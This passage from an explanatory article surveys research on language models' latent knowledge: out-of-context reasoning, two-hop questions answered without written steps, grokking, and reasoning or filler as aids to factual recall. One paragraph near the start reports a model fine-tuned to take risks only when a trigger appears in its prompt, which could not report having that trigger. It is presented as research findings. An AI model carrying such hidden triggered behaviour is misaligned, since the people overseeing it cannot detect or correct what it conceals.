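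This is the reverse of what Lampinen and colleagues found, but they gave the model the same texts in context and in fine-tuning, whereas the fine-tuned models here saw far more examples than would fit in the context. The tasks also differ. A sentence about a film director contains the complete fact, and the model only has to use it in a new way. The distance task requires combining thousands of distances, each of which gives almost no information by itself, and training does this.

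### One added direction

In 2025 a group of researchers looked inside a model to see what it learns in such experiments. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the hidden cities, the functions, and the risky choices after which a model describes itself as risk-loving. As a model runs, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as its *activations*. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that fine-tuning a single layer did little more than add a fixed list of numbers v to the model's activations h, so that

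h became h + v.

The addition could vary in size, but its direction was almost the same for the training examples as for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

The researchers then kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the list v. For the cities and functions, they added v wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

They propose that the model already represents London, for example, and that other parts of it use this representation to answer questions about London's country or food. Training on distances finds a direction that makes "City 12345" affect those parts as London does. For the model trained to be safe, the words most closely linked to the direction included "reduce", "lowering" and "cautious" in several languages, as well as "clarinet".

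The paper presents this as a loose hypothesis, and some of its results are messy. The direction learned for a city or function had little in common with the one found by subtracting the code name's activations from the real name's. Training again from a different starting point produced a different direction. Several directions seem to have the same effect, so we can't assume that any one of them is the model's concept of London.

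In a harder task, a model learned to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind but could not report that it had such a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning failed in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether a single direction is too simple for the task.

It may seem generous to call any of this reasoning. Training adjusted the weights in small steps that improved the model's predictions, and the change that worked best for thousands of distances made the code name behave like Paris. The model didn't derive the city from the distances as premises. If any inference took place, it happened during training, and the model contains only the result.

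The weights already stored the answers to the later questions, such as what people eat in Paris, before the model was trained on the code name. Evans defines out-of-context reasoning by what the conclusion requires, and under that definition the result can still be called reasoning, since a person would have to reason to get from the distances to the food. But these experiments don't show that models silently work through chains of premises.

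The result also suggests why models can identify the hidden cities but show the reversal curse. A model that links a code name to Paris can use everything it has learned about Paris. But Daphne Barrington and her film are both invented, so the model has no existing concept that connects them in both directions.

### Which consequences training draws

Most of these findings fit the rule that training tends to draw a conclusion if it helps the model predict its training texts. Working out that City 50337 is Paris helps the model predict the next distance, working out the rule behind a list of numbers helps it predict the next number, and knowing that similar animals have similar properties helps it predict the next sentence about an animal. Conclusions that don't help with the training texts tend to remain latent. A model can learn to complete "Daphne Barrington is the director of" with the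 right film without being able to name the director when given the film. It can also predict every message in a codebook's training texts without learning to encode a symbol that none of them contains.

The chatbots fit this less well. A model doesn't need to produce German to predict sentences saying that Pangolin speaks it. Repeating a description in hundreds of wordings may tie Pangolin so closely to German that the model responds in German when prompted with the name.

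By this rule, the sceptics' comparison to a bag of map pieces is also only partly right. When thousands of pieces all point to something the model already knows, training can combine them so that the model can answer directly. But when a model stores a fact and can't recall it in reverse, that fact is much like a loose piece. The model can easily reverse the same fact in context, so its difficulty is in accessing the stored fact rather than reasoning about it.

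Training will probably not draw the conclusion that the enzyme breaks down the plastic, because that conclusion doesn't make either the paper on the enzyme or the paper on the plastic easier to predict. The model will have to combine the two facts when someone asks. But suppose that no text says the enzyme needs heat, while hundreds of laboratory reports give its activity at different temperatures. Treating it as a heat-loving enzyme would make each new measurement easier to predict, so by the same reasoning training should lead the model to do that. If the model already knows about heat-loving enzymes, it may then be able to say at once that this one won't clean up plastic in the sea. In that case, it would have learned something more useful from the scattered measurements than from a single sentence stating the temperature limit.

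## Can a model combine stored facts without writing out the steps?

If training doesn't connect the fact about the enzyme with the fact about the plastic, a model that answers without writing out the steps has to combine them in a single forward pass. Researchers usually study this with *two-hop questions*, which require two facts and omit the term that connects them. An example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The missing term, John Lennon, is the *bridge entity*, and the answer is Yoko Ono.

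### Two lookups in the right order

Without writing anything, the model has to look up who performed "Imagine" and then look up that person's spouse. It can't do both at once, because it needs to find Lennon before it can look up his spouse.

It therefore matters where the facts are in the model. Some research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers, and a forward pass goes through the layers only once. Suppose a model has 32 layers, with the fact about the song in layer 10 and the fact about the marriage in layer 20. The model identifies Lennon at layer 10 and can then look up his marriage at layer 20. If the facts are the other way round, it identifies Lennon only at layer 20, after it has passed the layer with the fact about his marriage. Writing "John Lennon" solves the problem, because the next forward pass starts again at the first layer with his name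 in the context.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order half the time. A model whose only problem was the order of its facts should then get about half of all two-hop questions right, or more if it stores some facts in several places. If a model does much worse than that, it must have another problem.

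### Misleading successes and misleading failures

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without doing both lookups. Many texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model may have learned to go straight from one to the other. The association doesn't have to be relevant to the question. For example, which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? The answer is the United States, because Los Angeles hosted the 1984 games. But Johansson is American, so a model that just named her country would also be right.

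Deleting part of the question can reveal such shortcuts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) also gave their models the incomplete prompts "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model completed either with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model.

This removes only associations strong enough to show up by themselves. A stricter control is to exclude every question whose first and last terms, such as "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono", may have appeared together in the training texts. To apply it, testers search large collections of text for documents that contain both terms. This would exclude the Olympics question, because many pages mention both Johansson and the United States. But many developers don't publish their training texts, so testers often have to search other collections and hope they are similar. The control also excludes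 some fair questions, because a page can mention two things without connecting them. According to Balesni, Korbak and Evans, earlier work found that memorised answers could explain much, but not all, of models' success at answering real two-hop questions directly.

Inventing the facts avoids this problem, but a model may then fail to combine them because of the way researchers taught them. Many training texts describe John Lennon, variously as a singer, a husband, a Beatle and a murder victim, whereas an invented person appears only during a short period of fine-tuning, in sentences that all repeat the same one or two facts.

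### 693 invented couples

To test whether models can combine stored facts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned models on them. The two-hop question for this pair is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

For 450 of the couples, the training texts included the separate facts and the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps. This gave the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the training texts included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

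They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four could recall the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check the probability each model gave the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from another question, so the models weren't narrowly missing the right answer.

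The researchers then tried two fixes, both with Llama. To put the facts in the right order, they trained only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. They repeated this sequence once, but direct answers stayed at chance, so the order of the facts across the layers can't have been the only obstacle.

They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer as soon as the question had described it. The model learned to do this for the couples in its practice questions, but not for new ones. This failure is harder to interpret because the training never produced a model that reliably represented Hay in its tenth layer, so we don't know whether such a model would go on to find Showing.

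Llama's direct answers rose above chance when each training document contained both facts about a couple. They also rose above chance without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

The result with shared documents is weak evidence of reasoning. When "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same document, training can link them directly, so the model can answer without using Hay. Putting unrelated facts between them lowered accuracy but didn't remove the effect. Even so, a model could do better than guessing among all the cities by picking any city from the right document.

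When the facts are in the prompt, the model has to combine them but doesn't have to find them in its weights, and models don't learn to do even this easily. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* tested this ability with seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last prompted the model for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. After training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first. No smaller model in the tests reliably beat guessing.

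### One invented fact and one real one

In their last experiment, Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented only the fact that leads to the bridge entity. For example, they taught Llama that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked what year her favourite language first appeared, or who created it. Llama had learned these facts about Scala in pretraining, but no text could have linked them to Nadia.

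The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. Assuming a correct answer required recalling both facts, Llama succeeded in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could recall both.

A model may still be able to guess the answers to some questions of this type. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess that Nadia comes from Finland without having learned anything about her. But it couldn't guess her favourite programming language from her name. We can therefore be confident that a language model can combine two facts it learned separately without writing out the steps, although this one did so unreliably.

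| How Llama met the two facts | Direct answers to two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | At chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance, possibly through a direct link |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, the other from pretraining | About 20% correct |

Llama 3 8B is small and old by current standards. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that recent frontier models answer considerably more two-hop questions directly, though they still get many wrong.

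### Signs of the missing step inside models

Researchers have also looked for the bridge entity inside models as they answer. An early attempt, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If a model does both lookups, then the more strongly it represents Stevie Wonder, the more its answer should resemble its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The paper found substantial evidence that models identified the singer, but only moderate evidence that they then used his identity to find his mother. Larger models showed stronger evidence of the first step, but size made no clear difference to the second.

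Biran and colleagues located the two steps more precisely. They prepared 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and studied six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They copied a model's internal state at a given layer into a separate prompt that led the model to generate a description of what that state represented. If the state at the word "Imagine" produced a description of Lennon, the model had probably completed the first lookup by that layer.

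In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the answer appeared at about layer 13 or 14. When the model answered incorrectly even though it had stored both facts, the bridge entity appeared at about layer 12 and the answer, if it appeared at all, at about layer 17. This suggests that the model failed because the bridge entity appeared too late. However, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, so lateness can't explain every failure.

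If a model identifies Lennon in too late a layer, moving that information to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues copied the model's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the forward pass continue from there. At least one such transfer produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the prompt.

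These percentages are on the high side because a question counted as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a model with 40 layers has 780 such pairs. Some repairs may have been luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. But the transfer adds no facts to the model, so the successes suggest that the information it needed was often in layers the computation had already passed.

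The Dallas example is still the clearest evidence that a model's answer depends on the bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer by replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of Texas. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they also replaced the model's representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym". When they then asked for the opposite of "small", the model answered "little".

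Such a replacement is better evidence than finding the bridge entity, because a model can represent something without using it. But Dallas, Texas and Austin are familiar names that appear together in many texts, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a model would handle a fact from one obscure chemistry paper.

### Small models that learn to combine facts

To find out how this ability develops, researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) created 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts connecting them. The model learned every fact individually. It also saw many two-hop examples, which combined facts from 95% of the set and left out the other 5%.

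The model fitted its training examples after about 14,000 training steps, but up to that point it got no more than 9.2% of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered new combinations of the practised facts almost perfectly. Researchers call this late improvement *grokking*.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the model has to store. It could memorise the 40,000 facts and all 273,600 two-hop training examples, 313,600 items in total. Or it could store the facts twice, once in its lower layers for the first lookup and once in its upper layers for the second, which takes at most 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training gradually favours the more compact solution. In support of this, the model learned to combine facts sooner when the training set contained more two-hop examples per fact, while adding more facts at the same ratio made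 no difference.

The model never learned to combine the facts that had been set aside, even after two million training steps. No training question had used those facts as its second step, so nothing led the model to store a copy of them in its upper layers.

Wang and colleagues inferred that before grokking, the model mostly went straight from the question to a memorised answer. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found instead that, at least on familiar data, a model already followed the same path through its layers before grokking as it did afterwards. The paper argues that long training mainly fits the memorised facts into that path. However, it used different models, transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers, so both accounts may be right about the models they describe.

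Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the importance of practice more directly. They removed every training question that used certain facts as the second step. The model then failed on all new questions that needed those facts as the second step, although it had practised them as the first step and still did well on everything else. When a fact appeared more often as the second step, the model learned to use it there sooner.

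Ye and colleagues also found that they could identify the bridge entity from the model's middle layers before the model could answer new two-hop questions. While the model had only memorised its training examples, they succeeded in 92% of cases involving practised facts. Detecting a bridge entity such as Lennon therefore doesn't show that the model can use it to answer a question. Later, the model came to represent the same entity in much the same way whichever question had led to it.

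Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why practice matters so much. When a small model learns a single fact, such as who Lennon's spouse is, its lower layers can find the answer, so its upper layers learn only to turn "Yoko Ono" into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Lennon instead and have to look up his spouse themselves, which they can do only after training on two-hop examples.

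The researchers tested this by making the upper four layers of an eight-layer model identical to the lower four, so the model ran the same four layers twice. Any fact it learned was then available for both lookups. In the table, "practised" facts are those the model saw combined in two-hop questions during training.

| Fact leading to the bridge entity | Fact leading to the answer | Standard model | Repeated layers, symbols | Repeated layers, English text |
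|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Not practised | Practised | Succeeds later in training | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Not practised | Fails | 97% | 79% |
| Not practised | Not practised | Fails | 84% | 66% |

The English text came from real facts in Wikidata, so the improvement isn't limited to meaningless symbols. The models were still small and trained only for this purpose.

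A sceptic could cite these results as support, because a person who knows whom Lennon married doesn't have to learn it again to say whom the performer of "Imagine" married, whereas a standard transformer apparently does. A defender could reply that the same facts became usable once the model could go through its layers a second time, which also happens when it writes down "John Lennon" and reads it back. On both views, the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it at the point in its computation where it is needed.

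### Why facts from pretraining combine better

Llama could recall the invented facts about couples and combine them in writing, and it could combine an invented fact about Nadia with a real one about Scala without writing out the steps. This suggests that the problem isn't simply that fine-tuning stores facts badly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans also found that differences in the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases didn't explain the gap between the two experiments.

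Pretraining may instead store a well-known fact in both lower and upper layers, because the fact appears thousands of times in the training data. This probably helps, but it can't be enough, since Llama still failed when the researchers stored the birthplaces in higher layers than the marriages.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans favour an explanation based on how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. To answer a two-hop question, it has to use the representation it formed for producing the name as if it had just read the name, and the two may not match. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the two representations were in their small models, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The bridge entity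 scored about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the one with repeated layers. Pretraining might reduce the mismatch for Scala, which the model has both read and produced in many different contexts.

Practice is a more specific explanation and seems to fit the results better. The test couples resemble the last row of the table, because the model had never used either fact in a two-hop question. Nadia's case resembles the second row. The fact about her was new, but the model needed it only for the first step, to get to Scala. The model may have practised the second step, from Scala to its creator, during pretraining, for instance by reading about the creator of the language a piece of software was written in. Small models also managed such combinations, though only late in training.

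This explanation assumes that Llama works like an eight-layer transformer trained on 40,000 facts, and nobody knows how often pretraining gives a model practice with any particular fact. A reversed version of the Nadia experiment would help to test the explanation. Researchers could teach a model that Scala's users hold their annual meeting in an invented town, and then ask where the annual meeting is held for users of the language that Apache Spark is written in. The model already knows that Spark is written in Scala. It should sometimes name the town directly if a familiar bridge entity is enough, but fail if it needs practice with the fact that leads to the answer.

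The difference would matter for the enzyme. Suppose the model has long known which bond holds the plastic together and has just learned which bond the enzyme cuts. If someone asks what the enzyme might break down, the model can use the new fact to get from the enzyme to the bond, then the older fact, which it may have practised using this way, to get from the bond to the plastic, as in the question about Nadia. But a chemist who starts with the plastic is more likely to ask what could break it down. The model then has to use the older fact first, to get from the plastic to the bond, and the new fact second, to get from the bond to the enzyme. It has had no practice using the new fact as a second step, and may also have learned it only in the direction from enzyme to bond.

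## What written reasoning adds when the fact is already stored

Researchers have found that models answer many more questions like "Who wrote this novel?" correctly when they can reason first. Such a question depends on a single fact, so a model with that fact in its weights has nothing to combine or derive. A model that has to reason before it can answer may therefore already have the answer in its weights.

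### Recalling single facts

*Thinking to Recall* describes the most detailed tests of this effect. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Each model answered, without web search, 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult test of factual knowledge, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, about who wrote a book, whom someone married, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician.

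The researchers measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model names the author of one book in 5% of its attempts and the author of another in only one attempt out of 10,000.

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

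In 100 attempts, the model will almost certainly name the first author but probably not the second. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, direct answers would catch up as the number of attempts grew. Studies comparing models before and after training to reason have usually found this in mathematics and programming. On the factual questions, however, reasoning kept its advantage up to 100 attempts, the most the researchers tried, and the advantage often grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. So reasoning can bring out answers that a model would hardly ever give directly.

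Some of the questions might have needed several steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels the ones that do, and the models gained no more from reasoning on these than on the simple ones. This comparison is weak, because only about a tenth of the questions have such a label and the researchers didn't compare simple and complex versions of the same question. But it suggests that breaking questions into steps wasn't the main benefit.

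*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports a similar effect in other models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.2% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Telling the model to "think step by step" added about one more point, but didn't help with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt infer that models trained to reason about mathematics and code don't automatically reason in the way that best helps them recall facts.

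Training the model on other trivia questions, with rewards for correct answers, then raised its score to 70.0%. After training, the model often just mentioned the right answer sooner, and its reasoning wasn't noticeably more logical. The paper concludes that reasoning for recall "need not be deductive or human-interpretable", since any text that helps the model recall the fact is enough.

### Extra computation

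Reasoning may help because it gives a model more computation before it answers, regardless of what the reasoning contains. *Thinking to Recall* tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

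The model might have done better only because training had accustomed it to answering after some reasoning. To test this, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." Repeating the sentence worked consistently better, so the extra length itself must have helped.

In one example, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It said 2019 when answering directly, but gave the correct year, 2018, after reasoning that only restated the question and planned a web search. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but gave a wrong answer after the single sentence. This example illustrates the general result, but it is weak evidence on its own because the model could have guessed a year close to the right one.

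On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute. But unlike a written "1989", they don't record an intermediate result for the model to read back, so they allow more parallel computation but not more sequential steps.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the answer. The filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 54% to about 72%, though very long filler helped less. In similar questions that required adding two remembered numbers, they could read both numbers from the model's internal states at the filler positions. When the model answered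 incorrectly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing. At least some of the benefit may therefore have come from more computation for the addition rather than from better recall.

Extra length seems to matter less once a model is already reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared shorter and longer reasoning that the same model produced for the same question, following the same plan. Across 25 models, the extra tokens barely changed the accuracy of those trained independently to reason. When longer reasoning did help, the benefit came from checking the work. Wang studied reasoning in general rather than recall, but the results fit the finding that the benefit of filler soon levels off.

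Filler may still provide much of the benefit of reasoning when a model has only one attempt. In a later analysis that left out a few dozen questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy with its own reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly higher than with filler. But over many attempts, no amount of filler worked as well as the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter most for answers that the model would otherwise rarely give.

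### Related facts as reminders

When the researchers read Gemini's reasoning, they found that the model mostly listed possible answers, recalled related facts and planned searches it couldn't carry out. It rarely produced a chain of deductions. They suspected that the related facts acted as reminders, an effect they call *factual priming*. The idea comes from a 1975 theory of human memory by Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus, in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. Ma and Hewitt's example is someone who tries to remember Australia's capital by thinking about its major cities and purpose-built capitals, and so arrives at Canberra.

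To test the idea, the researchers had another model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that only repeated the question or revealed the correct answer or the answer Gemini had chosen. With its reasoning switched off, Gemini did much better when given the remaining facts than when given filler of the same length, and it regained most of the benefit of full reasoning. It did better still when they put the list in place of its reasoning, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with far less text.

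The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. This may have made some questions easier. The researchers therefore tried removing every fact that mentioned the answer. Performance fell but stayed well above the result with filler.

One question was to name the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and the model still answered correctly from the rest of the list. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

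Many people would similarly have to count from A to find the tenth letter of the alphabet. They know the alphabet, but they learned it as a sequence and need the earlier letters to reach a later one. The list of kings also rules out nine wrong answers, so the model may be using it partly to eliminate candidates, which is closer to ordinary reasoning.

### When the reminders are false

A model that recalls related facts in its reasoning may get some of them wrong. The researchers used Gemini with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning traces per question, then separated the traces whose facts were all correct from those with at least one false fact.

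| Facts in the reasoning | Correct answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, which would produce a gap even if the false facts did no harm. So the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted how often the model was right in attempts with false facts against how often it was right in attempts without them, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would have meant that false facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This suggests that difficulty explains only part of the gap. It doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers didn't insert the false facts themselves, and an attempt that starts badly may lead to both.

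If the model used only reasoning that contained facts, all of them correct, its calculated accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Reasoning that helps a model recall an obscure fact about an enzyme can also lead it to a false one, so the benefit depends on how reliable the model's other knowledge of chemistry is.

### Missing facts and unreachable facts

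A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored it but couldn't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the text that normally comes before it. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names three former members of another band who formed the group "along with bassist". The model had to continue with "Bobby Paterson", or answer a question about the bassist after reading the same passage. It attempted each task eight times without reasoning, and had to be right in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one task.

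The standard for knowing a fact was stricter. Without the passage, the model had to pass four questions, two asking for the bassist and two for the band.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts, and with reasoning this fell to 11% or 12%. By these standards, most of their errors were on facts they had encoded but failed to recall.

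The difference between the two standards accounts for some of this. A model counted as encoding a fact if it passed one of two tasks, but as not knowing the fact if it failed even one of four questions. The passage may also have helped the model as well as showing what it had stored. The names of the other founders could act as reminders, as a model's own reasoning does, or help it guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that were hard to guess.

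Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover between 40% and 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of facts they hadn't encountered. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts, since deducing or guessing answers should have worked on more of the facts they hadn't stored. But the researchers acknowledge that a model lacking a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the other facts from which it could deduce it. Their stronger argument is that each question is about a single fact, so there is little to deduce.

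With reasoning, models trained to do it gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. Reasoning might also have made their answers more varied, and so more likely to include a correct one by luck, but variety alone can't explain the larger share. Google's Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, were more likely to get at least one answer right when prompted to reason but less likely to be right nearly every time, so variety may explain their gains.

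Reasoning helped most with rare facts. The researchers used visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how well known its facts were, and compared the most and least visited fifths of pages. Gemini 3 Pro's results were as follows:

| Measure | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly or with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

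Reasoning also helped with reversed facts. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning reduced this nine-point difference to two. Writing down the stored fact doesn't easily reverse it, but related facts may help the model recall the missing name. If so, reasoning should help less with an invented film director such as Daphne Barrington, about whom the model has learned nothing else.

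### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't give

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, looked for stored facts inside models. It tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The researchers also trained a linear probe on other questions to predict from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was correct.

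They define a model's knowledge of an answer as

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs,

where each pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one, and the model ranks the pair correctly if the right answer scores higher. The result depends on which score we use. One option is the probability that the model would produce the answer, and another is the probe's estimate that the answer is correct.

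For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The researchers paired each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, its replies ranked five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

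On average across the three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best measure based on the models' output. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers kept the tested facts out of the probe's training, so the probe didn't learn them there. But it could rank the correct answer only if it was given that answer. The results therefore show recognition rather than recall, just as a student may pick the right option in a multiple-choice exam without being able to name it.

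Training can enable models to recall some of these facts without written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct direct answers, then tested them on facts that hadn't come up in training. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46% on a set of real search questions. After training, the models correctly answered between 6% and 13% of the questions they had previously failed in all 128 attempts.

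A run of 128 failures doesn't prove that a fact is missing. If an answer has a 0.5% chance on each attempt, it will fail to appear in 128 attempts about half the time. Yang and colleagues also found that with 256 attempts, the untrained models could produce most of the answers that the trained models gave readily. They conclude that the training mostly made stored answers more likely and didn't add new facts. The training had little effect on a test where the models rarely answered correctly before it.

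### Whether an unreachable fact counts as known

Someone who can't think of an actor's name may remember it after listing his films, and we would normally say that she knew the name all along. If a model names a book's author only after listing related facts, it seems fair to say the same of the model, since those facts came from its own weights.

The case for saying that a model knows a fact is weaker when the model needs more help. In the encoding test, the Wikipedia passage supplied reminders that the model might not have produced on its own. In the tests with a probe, the researchers supplied the answer and trained a separate classifier to recognise it. If no prompt can get the model to produce a fact, its weights may still contain the fact in some sense, but the model can't use it to answer questions. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence under ideal conditions would include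 a fact that the model can recall by reasoning, but probably not one that only a probe can detect.

A sceptic can accept that the facts are stored and still doubt the model's understanding. If a chemist had trouble recalling a third of the facts in her field, even though she had learned them, we would hesitate to call her an expert. Many of the facts in these tests are much more obscure than that, though. Few music lovers could name Love and Money's bassist, for example. But obscure facts matter for Patel's question about discoveries, because an unnoticed connection may well depend on a paper few people have read, and a model is least likely to recall such a paper directly.

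More capable models may need less help from reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning helped Qwen3-32B most and Gemini 2.5 Pro least, and the researchers suggest that more capable models are better at using stored knowledge without it. But they measured gains relative to each model's score when answering directly, which makes the same improvement in percentage points look larger for a weaker model. An improvement from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain, while one from 40% to 50% counts as only 25%. Very weak models may also gain little. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, reasoning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's trivia score only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because the model had fewer stored facts to recall.

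These results affect how we should test whether a model can apply a stored fact. If a model recommends the heat-loving enzyme for cleaning the sea without reasoning first, it may not have recalled the enzyme's temperature limit, or it may have failed to connect that limit with the cold water. Testers can check by asking for the limit under the same conditions, with no written reasoning and no helpful passage. If the model can't give the limit, the wrong recommendation may be only a failure of recall. If it gives the limit but still recommends the enzyme, failure to recall that fact can't be the whole explanation.

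## Is a newly taught discovery applied like older knowledge?

To test whether language models can use what they have just learned, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, made up a mathematical operation called addiplication. The addiplication of x and y is

(x + y) × y,

so for 3 and 4 it is 7 × 4 = 28.

If we swap the numbers, we get 7 × 3 = 21, so the order matters. To find out when it doesn't, we can set the two results equal:

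(x + y) × y = (y + x) × x, which means that (x + y)(y − x) = 0.

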